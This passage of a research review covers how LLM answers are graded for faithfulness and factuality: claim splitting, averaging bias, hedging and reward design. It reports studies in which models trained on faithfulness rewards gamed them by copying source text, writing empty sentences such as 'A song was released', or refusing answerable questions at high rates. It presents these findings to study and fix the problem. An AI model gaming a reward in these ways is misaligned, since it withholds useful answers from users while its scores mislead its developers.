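| Benchmark | Summaries | Correlation with the minimum | Correlation with the average | Models for which the average did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
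| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm lowers the minimum to zero but moves the average only a little. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the labels followed the all-or-nothing rule, the minimum would still correlate better than the average as long as the models' error rate was below a certain limit. To estimate the error rate, one annotator labelled every sentence in 25 summaries from each benchmark. The models disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences, and every estimate was below the limit.

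This check is weaker than it looks. On AggreFact-CNN, the margin of error goes past the limit for all five models. On AggreFact-Other, the estimates come from only 28 usable sentences. The proof also assumes that the models err equally often in both directions, but they were instructed to reject a sentence when in doubt. Some of the gap may therefore come from a difference in strictness rather than from averaging, with people accepting reasonable inferences that the models rejected.

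Some summaries were labelled faithful even though they contained at least one sentence that all five models had rejected. These made up between 2% (AggreFact-CNN) and 40% (AggreFact-Other) of the summaries labelled faithful. Zhang and colleagues also had an annotator check those sentences by hand, in up to 25 summaries per benchmark. The source did not support 10 of 13 sentences on AggreFact-CNN, 22 of 28 on AggreFact-Other, 5 of 10 on DiverSumm and 24 of 27 on HaluEval, or 61 of 78 in total. Most of the others were unclear rather than supported.

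Some of the errors are substantial, such as a summary that puts Barcelona six points clear when the article says the manager is six *games* from winning the title. Others are text left over from a web page, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", which an annotator could reasonably ignore.

The benchmarks contain summaries labelled faithful despite real errors, but the audit cannot show why, because an annotator who overlooked a bad sentence would give the same label as one who noticed it and forgave it. In HaluEval, nobody judged the summaries. HaluEval counted existing reference summaries as faithful and used ChatGPT to write the unfaithful ones, so its correlations are not evidence of how people combine their judgments. Several labels in AggreFact also come from annotators who marked individual errors, and AggreFact then labelled a summary unfaithful if it had any.

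A second test used labels that people had given to single sentences. Zhang and colleagues split about 10,000 of these sentences into roughly five claims each. For all five models on both datasets, the average claim score correlated better with the labels than the minimum did. With Qwen3-32B, the correlations were 0.47 for the average and 0.34 for the minimum on one dataset, and 0.28 and 0.20 on the other. False alarms may explain part of this gap too. Zhang and colleagues checked 20 sentences that people had accepted but in which all five models had rejected a claim, and they confirmed an error in only nine. In one of those nine, the summary said a resolution passed "with unanimous support", but the source recorded only that the ayes had it.

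Averaging bias is plausible, but these experiments do not measure how common it is. The bias would matter to a developer who chooses a grader by its agreement with whole-summary labels, because a grader that passes a long summary with one bad sentence could score higher than one that applies the all-or-nothing rule correctly.

### How the size of a claim changes the verdict

All these calculations depend on what counts as one claim. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method. Its own example is "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could be one claim or three (that she won a medal, where, and when). The same text can therefore get different scores, as *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) notes.

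*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) shows how three systems split a short text about France. The text places the country in Europe and gives its population in 2026 as 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. VERISCORE keeps the details together and produces two claims. RefChecker produces four short statements, three of which repeat the population figure. TriQua, the system proposed in the paper, attaches the year and the exclusion to the population claim as separately graded details. The table shows what the scores would be if one item were wrong and the grader marked only the parts containing it as wrong.

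| System | Units graded | Only the year is wrong | Only the population is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VERISCORE* | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| RefChecker | 4 | 75% | 25% |
| TriQua | 4 | 75% | 75% |

Splitting an answer into smaller claims usually reduces the effect of an error on the score, but it can also count one error three times. TriQua avoids that, though it still gives credit for the year even when the population figure attached to it is wrong. On 157 biographies, its scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of the other two systems. However, the human scores measured the share of small claims that were supported, which favours systems that split finely.

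Bundling can also hide an error. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), if the evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts the third, a grading model may accept the whole claim. Splitting the claim exposes the contradicted part, but the method in *CREDENCE* then takes the majority verdict of the parts, so it could still accept the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) instead accepts a claim only if every part passes. Under that rule, splitting claims into two to four parts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, and the results for smaller specialised graders were mixed. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also reports that the effect of splitting differs between graders, so a developer has to test a splitting method with the grader that will use it.

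Suppose an answer about the Leeds item reads "The clinic closed on 3 May, which took staff by surprise." A strict grader who treats the sentence as one claim will reject it and score it 0%. If the sentence is split into the closure and the surprise, it scores 50%. If the date is also separated from the fact of the closure, it scores 67%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a grader who never made mistakes would fail the sentence however it was split. But each extra claim gives a fallible grader another chance to reject a claim wrongly. If splitting turned 20 claims into 40 and the grader still accepted each one 95% of the time, the chance that the whole answer passed would fall from 36% to 13%.

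## Whether strict grading makes models copy and say less

Many scoring rules let a model raise its score by leaving out claims that the grader might reject. If the score is also the training reward, a model might learn to copy sentences from the source and write little else. The argument that it will do so has three premises:

1. The grader accepts copied text more often than text in the model's own words.
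2. Training makes the model write more of whatever the grader accepts.
3. Nothing else in the reward protects the content of the answer.

None of these premises requires a strict grader. A strict grader widens the gap in the first premise, but even a perfectly accurate grader would accept copied text more often if models make more mistakes in their own words.

### Copied sentences are safer

Researchers first encountered this problem in automatic summarisation. Pham and colleagues cite Ladhak and colleagues (2022) and Dreyer and colleagues (2023) for the finding that faithfulness metrics favour copied text, so summaries often become more faithful just by copying more. They also cite Roit and colleagues (2023), who used entailment as a training reward, as evidence that this can make summaries more consistent with the source but less informative.

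Pham and colleagues studied this problem in answers written from retrieved passages. They counted a word as copied if it belonged to a run of at least five words that also appeared in the passages. A sentence was *copied* if at least half its words were copied, and *authored* otherwise. They sampled eight answers per question from four models on four question sets. The checking model that later supplied the training reward rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the answering model and the question set.

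A checking model might favor copied sentences just because their words overlap with the source, so human labels are better evidence. They show that copying is safer, at least for faithfulness. In RAGTruth, where annotators marked the errors in model answers, 12.2% of authored sentences contained an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. The error rate fell steadily as copying increased, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copied wording to 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

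A short equation shows how much copying is worth. Let *s*<sub>a</sub> be the share of authored sentences that the grader accepts, *s*<sub>c</sub> the share of copied sentences that it accepts, and ρ the share of the answer's sentences that are copied. The reward is the share of all sentences that the grader accepts, so

R = (1 − ρ)*s*<sub>a</sub> + ρ*s*<sub>c</sub> = *s*<sub>a</sub> + ρ(*s*<sub>c</sub> − *s*<sub>a</sub>).

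A grader who agreed with the RAGTruth annotators would accept 87.8% of authored sentences and 98.1% of copied ones. The reward would then be 0.878 + 0.103ρ:

| Share of sentences copied | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| None | 87.8% |
| A quarter | 90.4% |
| Half | 93.0% |
| All | 98.1% |

A model that now writes every sentence itself could reach 93.0% by cutting its error rate from 12.2% to about 7%, which would require using the passages much better. It could also reach 93.0% by starting to copy half of its sentences and making errors in the rest at the same rate as before. The equation does not predict which of these a model will learn, because training could also raise *s*<sub>a</sub>.

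### What models learned from the reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on this reward in several ways. The table gives the results on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. The "empty" column gives the share of supported authored sentences that the checking model accepts when it sees only the question. An example is "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the model's answer.

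| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

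As predicted, training with plain GRPO nearly doubled the share of copied words and shortened answers from 74 words to 14. Exact match fell by more than a third, while the reward rose to almost 99%. The share of answers with no authored sentence rose from 15% to 81%.

The same training had a different effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Its share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and it ended up writing sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8%, with an exact match of 0.5. There was only one run for each model, but the results show that copying is just one way to score well on a reward that ignores content.

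A common defence is a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving far from the word probabilities it had before training. With Qwen3.5-9B, the penalty held copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. With the two Llama models, copying increased on all five sets of test questions despite the penalty.

Pham and colleagues also tried penalizing copying directly, by subtracting a multiple of the share of copied words from the reward. They set the multiple at 0.071 for this model, the gap between its *s*<sub>c</sub> and *s*<sub>a</sub>, so that copying would no longer increase the reward. Copying fell sharply, but the model then declined 64.5% of the questions. The average reward was still 92%, so the checking model must have accepted nearly all of those refusals. Across all the test questions and models, 47% of the refusals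 after this training were wrong, because the passages answered the question at least in part.

DPO, which learns from pairs of finished answers, also increased copying. Copying rose to 44.9% even when the two answers in each pair copied almost equally.

GRPO contributes to the difficulty by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues calculated that, among the sentences in their sampled answers with a nonzero advantage, GRPO would reinforce 72% of the copied ones, 59% of the empty ones, and 76% of those that were authored, supported and not empty.

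### Authored-Sentence Credit

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), rewards a model only for supported sentences that it writes itself. It works in four steps:

1. A copied sentence gets no credit.
2. The checking model reads each remaining sentence with only the question. If it accepts the sentence, the sentence is empty and gets no credit.
3. The checking model reads the other sentences with the passages and estimates the probability *p* that the passages support each one. The credit is 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5 if *p* is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. A probability of 0.75 earns 0.58, and 0.9 earns 0.85.
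4. The training program calculates advantages as GRPO does, but for single sentences. It compares each sentence's credit with the credits of all sentences in all answers to the same question.

Suppose a user asks when the Leeds clinic closed and how much notice staff had, and a model writes two answers of two sentences each. The checking model accepts the first three of these four sentences and rejects the last. It gives the second sentence a probability of 0.9.

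| Answer | Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | ASC credit | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Leeds clinic closed on 3 May. (copied) | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | Staff had two days' notice. | +1 | 0.85 | +1.73 |
| 2 | The clinic closed. (empty) | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | The closure took staff by surprise. | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

GRPO encourages the copied sentence as much as the one about notice, while ASC discourages the copied sentence even though it is correct and answers half the question. The model being trained could still give the date by writing that the clinic shut on 3 May. ASC doesn't help with claim F, the surprise, because whether a claim counts as supported still depends on the checking model's output. If the checking model rejects F, the model being trained gets the same credit for F as for an invention like claim G.

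Pham and colleagues trained four models this way and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. In all 20 combinations, the error rate among authored sentences fell (by a median of 38%) and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose (by a median of 46%). Copying, empty sentences and refusals all fell. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average share of copied words fell from 28% to 22%, answers grew from 97 words to 109, and exact match on ASQA stayed at about 45.

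The 38% drop, measured for Llama-3.1-8B on the full set of questions, comes from a grading model with a very lenient threshold. It counts a sentence as an error only if it puts the probability of support below 3.5 in ten billion. Pham and colleagues chose this cut-off because it matched human labels best. Human annotators found a smaller drop of a quarter. They checked one authored sentence from the same model's answer to each of 250 of those questions, before and after training, and the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

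ASC's answers were also not clearly better overall. Two language models comparing whole answers chose ASC's over the untrained model's about half the time. People preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, and had no clear preference in the rest.

A model trained with ASC also answers too often. When the untrained model had rightly refused and the ASC model answered, the main grading model usually rated the refusal higher. A close paraphrase counts as authored, so a model could in principle copy text and change every fifth word, but the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than they did before training in 17 of the 20 combinations. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading models have.

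### Fewer claims, and irrelevant ones

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that training on a strict grader's verdicts makes models say less. Its grading model had instructions to be "extremely strict" and to use no world knowledge. An answer earned the main reward only if every claim passed, and a thin answer lost up to 0.2 points.

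The table shows the results on FACTS Grounding, Google's benchmark of questions about long documents, when the reward covered only the final answer, not the model's reasoning. The last two columns can be calculated from the number of claims and their accuracy.

| Model | Answers with every claim supported | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before | 35.0% | 14.2 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
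| MiMo-7B, after | 82.3% | 6.2 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 47.1% | 8.5 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 82.4% | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

MiMo-7B dropped about three supported claims for every unsupported one. Some of those supported claims may have been padding, but a reader who wanted detail would probably have found the rest useful.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to prevent this. One rewarded the model when a judge rated its answer more informative than the original model's. That did not increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge rated short, accurate answers above long ones with errors. The other rewarded the number of claims, which made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

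Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, also used an all-or-nothing reward, but their model kept nearly all its correct claims. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer from memory and checked the answers against web pages. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

One likely reason for the difference is that Qwen3-8B had many more errors to remove. About 70% of its claims were wrong at the start, compared with 15% of MiMo-7B's. The rewards also differed. Chen, Asai and colleagues rejected an answer only if the web pages contradicted it, so a claim the pages did not mention could pass. They also used a KL penalty, and when they weakened it, the model began to give very short, uninformative answers. Wang and colleagues did not use a KL penalty.

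A model can also raise its score with true but irrelevant statements. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which a user asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with different rewards for factual answers from memory. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's.

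| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding precision leads to shorter answers, but when they did so, their model made more supported claims. Their formula may explain this, because it divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with one supported claim and no others therefore scores 1/2, while an answer with ten scores 10/11. This means the "precision" reward slightly favored longer answers, and GPT-4o rated the longer answers lower. Only adding a reward for relevance made the answers better than the original model's.

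An independent comparison found much smaller effects. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained one model with five published methods, including that of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. On a common benchmark, none of the resulting models was clearly better than the original. FAITH, a method whose reward suits short questions, often produced one-word answers. Its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the original model, but had the highest precision.

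Amatya and colleagues also found irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies written after training with the Chen and Kulikov method. They attribute these claims to the reward, but their figures make that doubtful. Removing irrelevant claims reduced the number of supported claims per biography by 1.1 for the trained model and 1.4 for the untrained model, so training had not made the problem worse. However, this run had only a tenth of the original method's training steps, which may be too few for a model to learn to exploit the reward.

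Even without any training, shorter answers can get higher faithfulness scores. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested 50 answers in each style and found that concise answers scored higher on faithfulness than verbose ones. After a statistical adjustment for length, the verbose answers scored higher (0.82 versus 0.71).

### What copying costs readers

Two studies of search tools suggest that readers find copied answers less useful. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), whom Pham and colleagues cite, found that search engines with more precise citations copied more from their sources, and that people considered their answers less useful.

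In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), Worledge and colleagues compared answers ranging from plain lists of source snippets to free rewording. Perceived usefulness was more than 200% higher for a GPT-4 system's freely reworded answers than for the snippets, but the share of text that the citations supported was less than half as large. The snippets probably seemed less useful than a well-written answer with copied sentences would, because they had no connecting text. Just cutting out their irrelevant parts made them noticeably more useful.

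Rewording does not have to reduce support that much. Worledge and colleagues also tested reworded answers that stayed within what the sources entail. These were about as fluent and useful as answers from Google's Gemini, whose citations covered over 80% less of the text. Both studies predate late 2024, and readers may judge newer systems differently.

Readers sometimes want an answer that copies the source. A lawyer may need the exact words of a clause, and a doctor the exact dose on a label. Quotations are also quicker to check. Worledge and colleagues' annotators took longer to check whether citations supported an answer as its wording moved further from the source. Long and colleagues (2026), also cited by Pham and colleagues, train models to copy more so that they hallucinate less.

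An ordinary faithfulness reward may not be enough where readers want quotations, although Pham and colleagues suggest it is. In their results, the model that copied most also lost more than a third of the reference answers. A quotation tool has to choose the right sentences, and rewarding support alone does not train a model to do that. A copied sentence can also mislead if the model leaves out the next one.

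### How FACTS Grounding rejects empty answers

To guard against thin answers, the FACTS benchmark disqualifies those that do not address the request. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which three models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) decided which answers to disqualify. One of the paper's examples of a failing answer is "The Great Depression was a difficult time in history with many causes and effects." It resembles the sentences about films and songs that Llama-3.1-8B learned to write.

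An answer failed only if all three judges rejected it. This filter lowered the average scores of the nine models tested by at most 3 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The filter was probably too lenient. The error rates that Jacovi and colleagues report on a test set of 450 answers imply that each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the answers that should have failed. Since all three judges had to reject an answer for it to fail, the filter must have missed at least about 81%.

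A model trained with even a perfect filter for empty answers could still drop most of the detail, because a six-claim answer that addresses the request passes just as a 14-claim answer does. A developer who wants fuller answers also has to reward relevant content.

### Strictness or missing content

The two hypothetical graders from earlier illustrate how much strictness adds to the incentive to copy. Suppose that 60% of the sentences a model writes itself are rewordings, 30% are sound inferences and 10% are inventions. Suppose also that every grader accepts all copied sentences and all rewordings. The strict grader accepts 20% of the inferences and 5% of the inventions, while the lenient one accepts 95% of the inferences and 60% of the inventions. A perfectly accurate grader accepts all the inferences and none of the inventions.

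| Grader | Authored sentences accepted | Gain in reward from copying everything |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 66.5% | 33.5 points |
| Accurate | 90.0% | 10.0 points |
| Lenient | 94.5% | 5.5 points |

Copying raises the score under all three graders, but the gain is six times as large under the strict grader as under the lenient one. The size of the gain may matter less in training than it appears to in the table, because GRPO's scaling can cancel it, as it can with the size of a penalty. In practice, a gain of only about 7 points, smaller than the gain under the accurate grader, was enough for copying to dominate Qwen3.5-9B's answers.

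The gap also depends on which model does the checking. On one set of sampled answers from Qwen3.5-9B, the checking model used for the reward rejected 23.9% of authored sentences and 3.0% of copied ones. Another checking model, AlignScore, was more lenient on authored sentences but stricter on copied ones, rejecting 10.7% and 8.5%. Training with AlignScore might therefore have encouraged much less copying.

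To separate strictness from the rest of the reward, an experiment would have to change only how much support the grader demands. None of these studies did that for answers written from sources, and a brief search found no other study that did. Three results come fairly close:

- Chen, Asai and colleagues changed a claim-by-claim reward so that it counted every claim the web pages did not contradict, instead of only those they supported. The model exploited this more lenient standard by writing correct but less relevant statements, and the quality of its answers fell. It was answering from memory, so it had no passages to copy.
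- Wang and colleagues got worse results in early tests with Gemini Flash as the grader than with GPT-OSS-120B, which they describe as stricter and more effective. The two graders probably differ in accuracy as well as strictness.
- *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) changed only the strictness of the program that checked answers to mathematics problems. Over 12 pairs of training runs, average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. A maths problem has a definite answer, however, so a model cannot score well by leaving the answer out.

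These results suggest that a more lenient grader would not stop models from exploiting a reward that ignores content, but they do not show that strictness is harmless. A model trained with the strict grader in the table would have little reason to make sound inferences, even if the developer used ASC to prevent copying. Pham and colleagues measured how closely the wording of authored sentences followed the passages, but not how many of those sentences were inferences.

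The missing experiment would be fairly easy to set up, because changing the prompt can change how strict a grader is. In tests by Jacovi and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted 98% of unfaithful answers and rejected 1% of faithful ones with one prompt. With another, those rates were 18% and 39%. A developer could train copies of one model on the same questions at several levels of strictness, each with and without a reward for relevant content, and then count the copied sentences, supported claims and sound inferences. If strictness is the main cause, copying should increase with it even when relevant content is rewarded. If the lack of a reward for content is the main cause, models trained without that reward should copy or write empty answers at every level of strictness.

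## Hedged claims and declined answers

Copying is not the only way for a model to avoid a claim that a grader might reject. The model can also soften the claim or decline to make it. Claim G, the invented reason for the Leeds closure, could appear in three versions:

- "The clinic closed because it was losing money."
- "The clinic may have been losing money."
- "The news item does not give a reason for the closure."

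The version with "because" is a fabrication, but the version about the news item is supported. It makes a definite claim, so it isn't really a hedge. The claim would be false if the item had a fourth sentence about a lost lease, so a grader who sees only part of the item cannot check it.

"May have been losing money" is harder to judge. It is hard to fault literally, since the item doesn't rule it out. But the item doesn't rule out a leaking roof either. Readers will assume the writer had a reason to mention money rather than the roof, and the item gives none. A grader who checks only the literal meaning would accept the sentence, while one who considers what readers will conclude would reject it. Rejecting it seems right for a summary, because people read summaries to learn what the source contains.

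### Three uses of a hedge

Words like "may", "probably" and "suggests" can do quite different things to a claim:

| What the hedge does | Example | What would make the sentence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the strength of the evidence | Staff were probably surprised, since they had only two days' notice | Evidence too weak for "probably" |
| Marks the claim as the model's own inference | The item doesn't describe how staff reacted, but my guess is that they were surprised | A description of their reaction in the item |
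| Makes the claim too weak to be wrong | The clinic may have been losing money | Almost nothing, short of a statement that it was profitable |

A grader can test for an empty hedge by replacing the hedged claim with a rival one and comparing how well the source supports each. "The clinic may have lost its lease" has exactly as much support as "The clinic may have been losing money", so the sentence gives no information about this particular closure. "Staff were probably surprised" is clearly better supported than "Staff were probably delighted", so that claim does depend on the evidence.

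Marking a claim as an inference stops readers from attributing it to the reporter, or to the doctor in a clinical note, but it doesn't make the inference any better supported. "My guess is that the clinic was losing money" is honest about where the claim comes from, but the guess is still groundless if nothing in the source supports it.

An accurate hedge can make a claim acceptable by reducing the harm it does if it is false. In the earlier example, an unqualified diagnosis had to be more than 90% likely. If writing "possible ulcer" made a false diagnosis no worse than a missing one, 50% would be enough. This works only if readers of the note notice the word "possible".

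Hedging can also make a well-supported claim worse. If the source states that a clinic closed on 3 May, the answer "The clinic may have closed on 3 May" adds unwarranted doubt. The answer still follows from the source, so a grader who tests only for entailment should accept it. Such a grader can catch overconfident claims but will miss this kind of excess caution.

### What graders do with hedges

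The graders described earlier treat hedges differently. The annotators of the AI-assistant conversations counted "probably because they were hungry" as an error, while the lenient grader of clinical notes accepted an ulcer described as "likely".

Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026), in *MISHAP-Bench*, give more detailed rules. Their benchmark has 12,000 questions about 3,000 audio clips, and it tests models that can listen to sound. Each question invites an unsupported answer, for example by asking which microphone someone used to record breaking glass. Half the questions concern the clip itself, and the other half concern facts about the world. For the factual half, the grading model's instructions include these rules:

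- Declining to answer is acceptable.
- A guess about who made a recording, or where, is acceptable if the answer labels it as a guess, because nobody could do better.
- A typical range is acceptable if the answer presents it as typical.
- A specific name, term or figure that is wrong, or that the model had no way of knowing, counts as a hallucination even with "likely" or "approximately" in front of it.
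- Any description of a book or study that does not exist is a hallucination, whatever caveats surround it.

The instructions summarise the approach as "A hedge is not a withdrawal." The grader ignores a figure that a model gives and then withdraws, but a figure hedged with "approximately" still counts. Under similar rules for the Leeds item, "The clinic had debts of approximately £200,000" would fail. "It may have been losing money" might pass as a labelled guess, so these rules are more lenient than the test with a rival claim.

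Seven researchers annotated 1,000 answers, with instructions to distinguish hallucination from explicit uncertainty. Soi and colleagues revised the grading instructions where the grading model's verdicts differed from the annotators'. They also compared the annotators' verdicts with the original scoring of two older audio benchmarks, which mark answers as right or wrong. On both benchmarks, the original scoring showed much more hallucination than the annotators found, partly because it counted admissions of uncertainty as hallucinations.

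### EMBER: the same answers with hedges added

A grading model may also react to a hedge when it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a test, EMBER, to measure this. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing, and had GPT-4o add expressions of certainty or uncertainty that language models often use. People then checked the results. The grading models had a reference answer, so a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" should not have affected their verdicts.

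The table shows how often five grading models accepted GPT-4's answers with and without an expression of uncertainty. Of these answers, 844 were correct and 156 were wrong.

| Grading model | Correct answers accepted: plain | Correct: hedged | Wrong answers accepted: plain | Wrong: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
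| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Four of the five became stricter when an answer contained a hedge. GPT-4o's reluctance to accept answers (c) rose from −0.27 to 0.29, and its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (d′) fell from 2.37 to 1.84. The effect was smaller on New Bing's answers, where the share of correct answers GPT-4o accepted fell from 88.9% to 82.3%.

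Hedging hardly affected the human annotators. Nine of them judged 100 of the items, three for each version, and were 87.3% accurate on the plain answers and 87.0% accurate on the hedged ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points across all 2,000 items. The human sample is too small to rule out a bias of a few points, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's would probably have been visible.

The bias can reverse a comparison between two models. In another test, Llama-3-70B, as the grader, chose the stronger model's answers over the weaker one's 58.6% of the time. When Lee and colleagues added hedges to only the stronger model's answers, the rate fell to 22.8%. Changing the grader's instructions reduced the bias somewhat but did not remove it.

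These grading models are more than two years old, and the size of the effect varied so much between them that the figures are weak evidence about current models. Some of the added phrases also go beyond hedging. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a grader could reasonably read as a refusal.

The results also apply less directly when a grader checks an answer against a source. In EMBER, adding a hedge never makes a correct answer incorrect. But a grader with a source may have a good reason to mark down "I'm not sure, but the clinic closed on 3 May", because the item leaves no doubt about the date. A developer could test for bias using claims like F, where a hedge is appropriate, by checking whether the grader accepts "probably surprised" more often than the same claim without "probably".

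### Wording, confidence and support

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) compared how decisively models worded their claims with how confident the models were. For example, if a model is equally likely to give two contradictory answers to a question, it should hedge whichever one it gives. Their measure penalises both too much hedging and too little. They tested several models on factual questions and found that the wording was a poor guide to the models' confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) addresses the same problem.

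Even wording that perfectly matches a model's confidence is not enough for grading against a source, because the model can be confident of a claim the source doesn't support. For example, a model may be correctly certain that six green jackets mean six Masters titles, and so state the titles as fact, even though the news story it was given mentions only the jackets. A reader checking the answer needs to know that the titles come from outside the story, and adding "probably" would express doubt without telling them that.

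Models can also be confident in wrong answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B was highly confident in most of its answers before they trained it, and that at every level of confidence, many answers were wrong. If the model's wording had matched its confidence, it would have stated many of those errors firmly.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, treats uncertainty as a matter of honesty. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) that it had reorganised the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An August update, listed in OpenAI's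 *Model Release Notes* (2026), had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

In a passage about risk, the October 2025 version also listed expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of mistakes such as a wrong medication dose (OpenAI, 2025). If limiting harm were the only aim, a model could hedge everything. But honesty counts against unnecessary hedges, since a model that writes "may have closed on 3 May" without reason for doubt overstates its uncertainty.

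Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A rule is usually easier to turn into a grading instruction than a virtue is. But a rule about truthfulness about uncertainty still leaves the grader to decide how much evidence "probably" requires. The rule also concerns the model's own uncertainty, so a developer who wants answers to stay within a source needs a separate instruction.

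### Training a model to decline

Declining to answer is easier to count than hedging, and *TruthRL* measures it directly. Wei and colleagues used GRPO, described earlier, to train models on questions with known answers. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and an answer such as "I don't know" earned 0. They compared this with a two-valued reward, under which declining also lost 1 point.

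Suppose a model writes two answers to a question, one wrong and one that declines. The two-valued reward gives both −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-valued reward gives the wrong answer −1 and the declined one 0, so training makes declining more likely. In a larger group, declining scores above the average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. The model should therefore learn to answer when it is right more often than wrong.

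Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieved documents, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. The break-even column shows the probability of being correct above which answering earns more, on average, than declining. If declining earns *r*, that probability is (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for declining | Break-even | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
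|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (two-valued) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model declined more often as the reward for declining rose. Raising the reward from −1 to 0 cut wrong answers by about 20 points and correct ones by fewer than 4. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut more correct answers (6.1 points) than wrong ones (3.6 points). The result with a reward of 0 did not depend much on the grading model, as the share of wrong answers was between 18% and 20% with three different graders.

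So training against wrong answers does not always make a model decline more. With the two-valued reward, the model almost stopped declining. With a reward of 0, it declined three times as many questions as before training, but it also answered more questions correctly.

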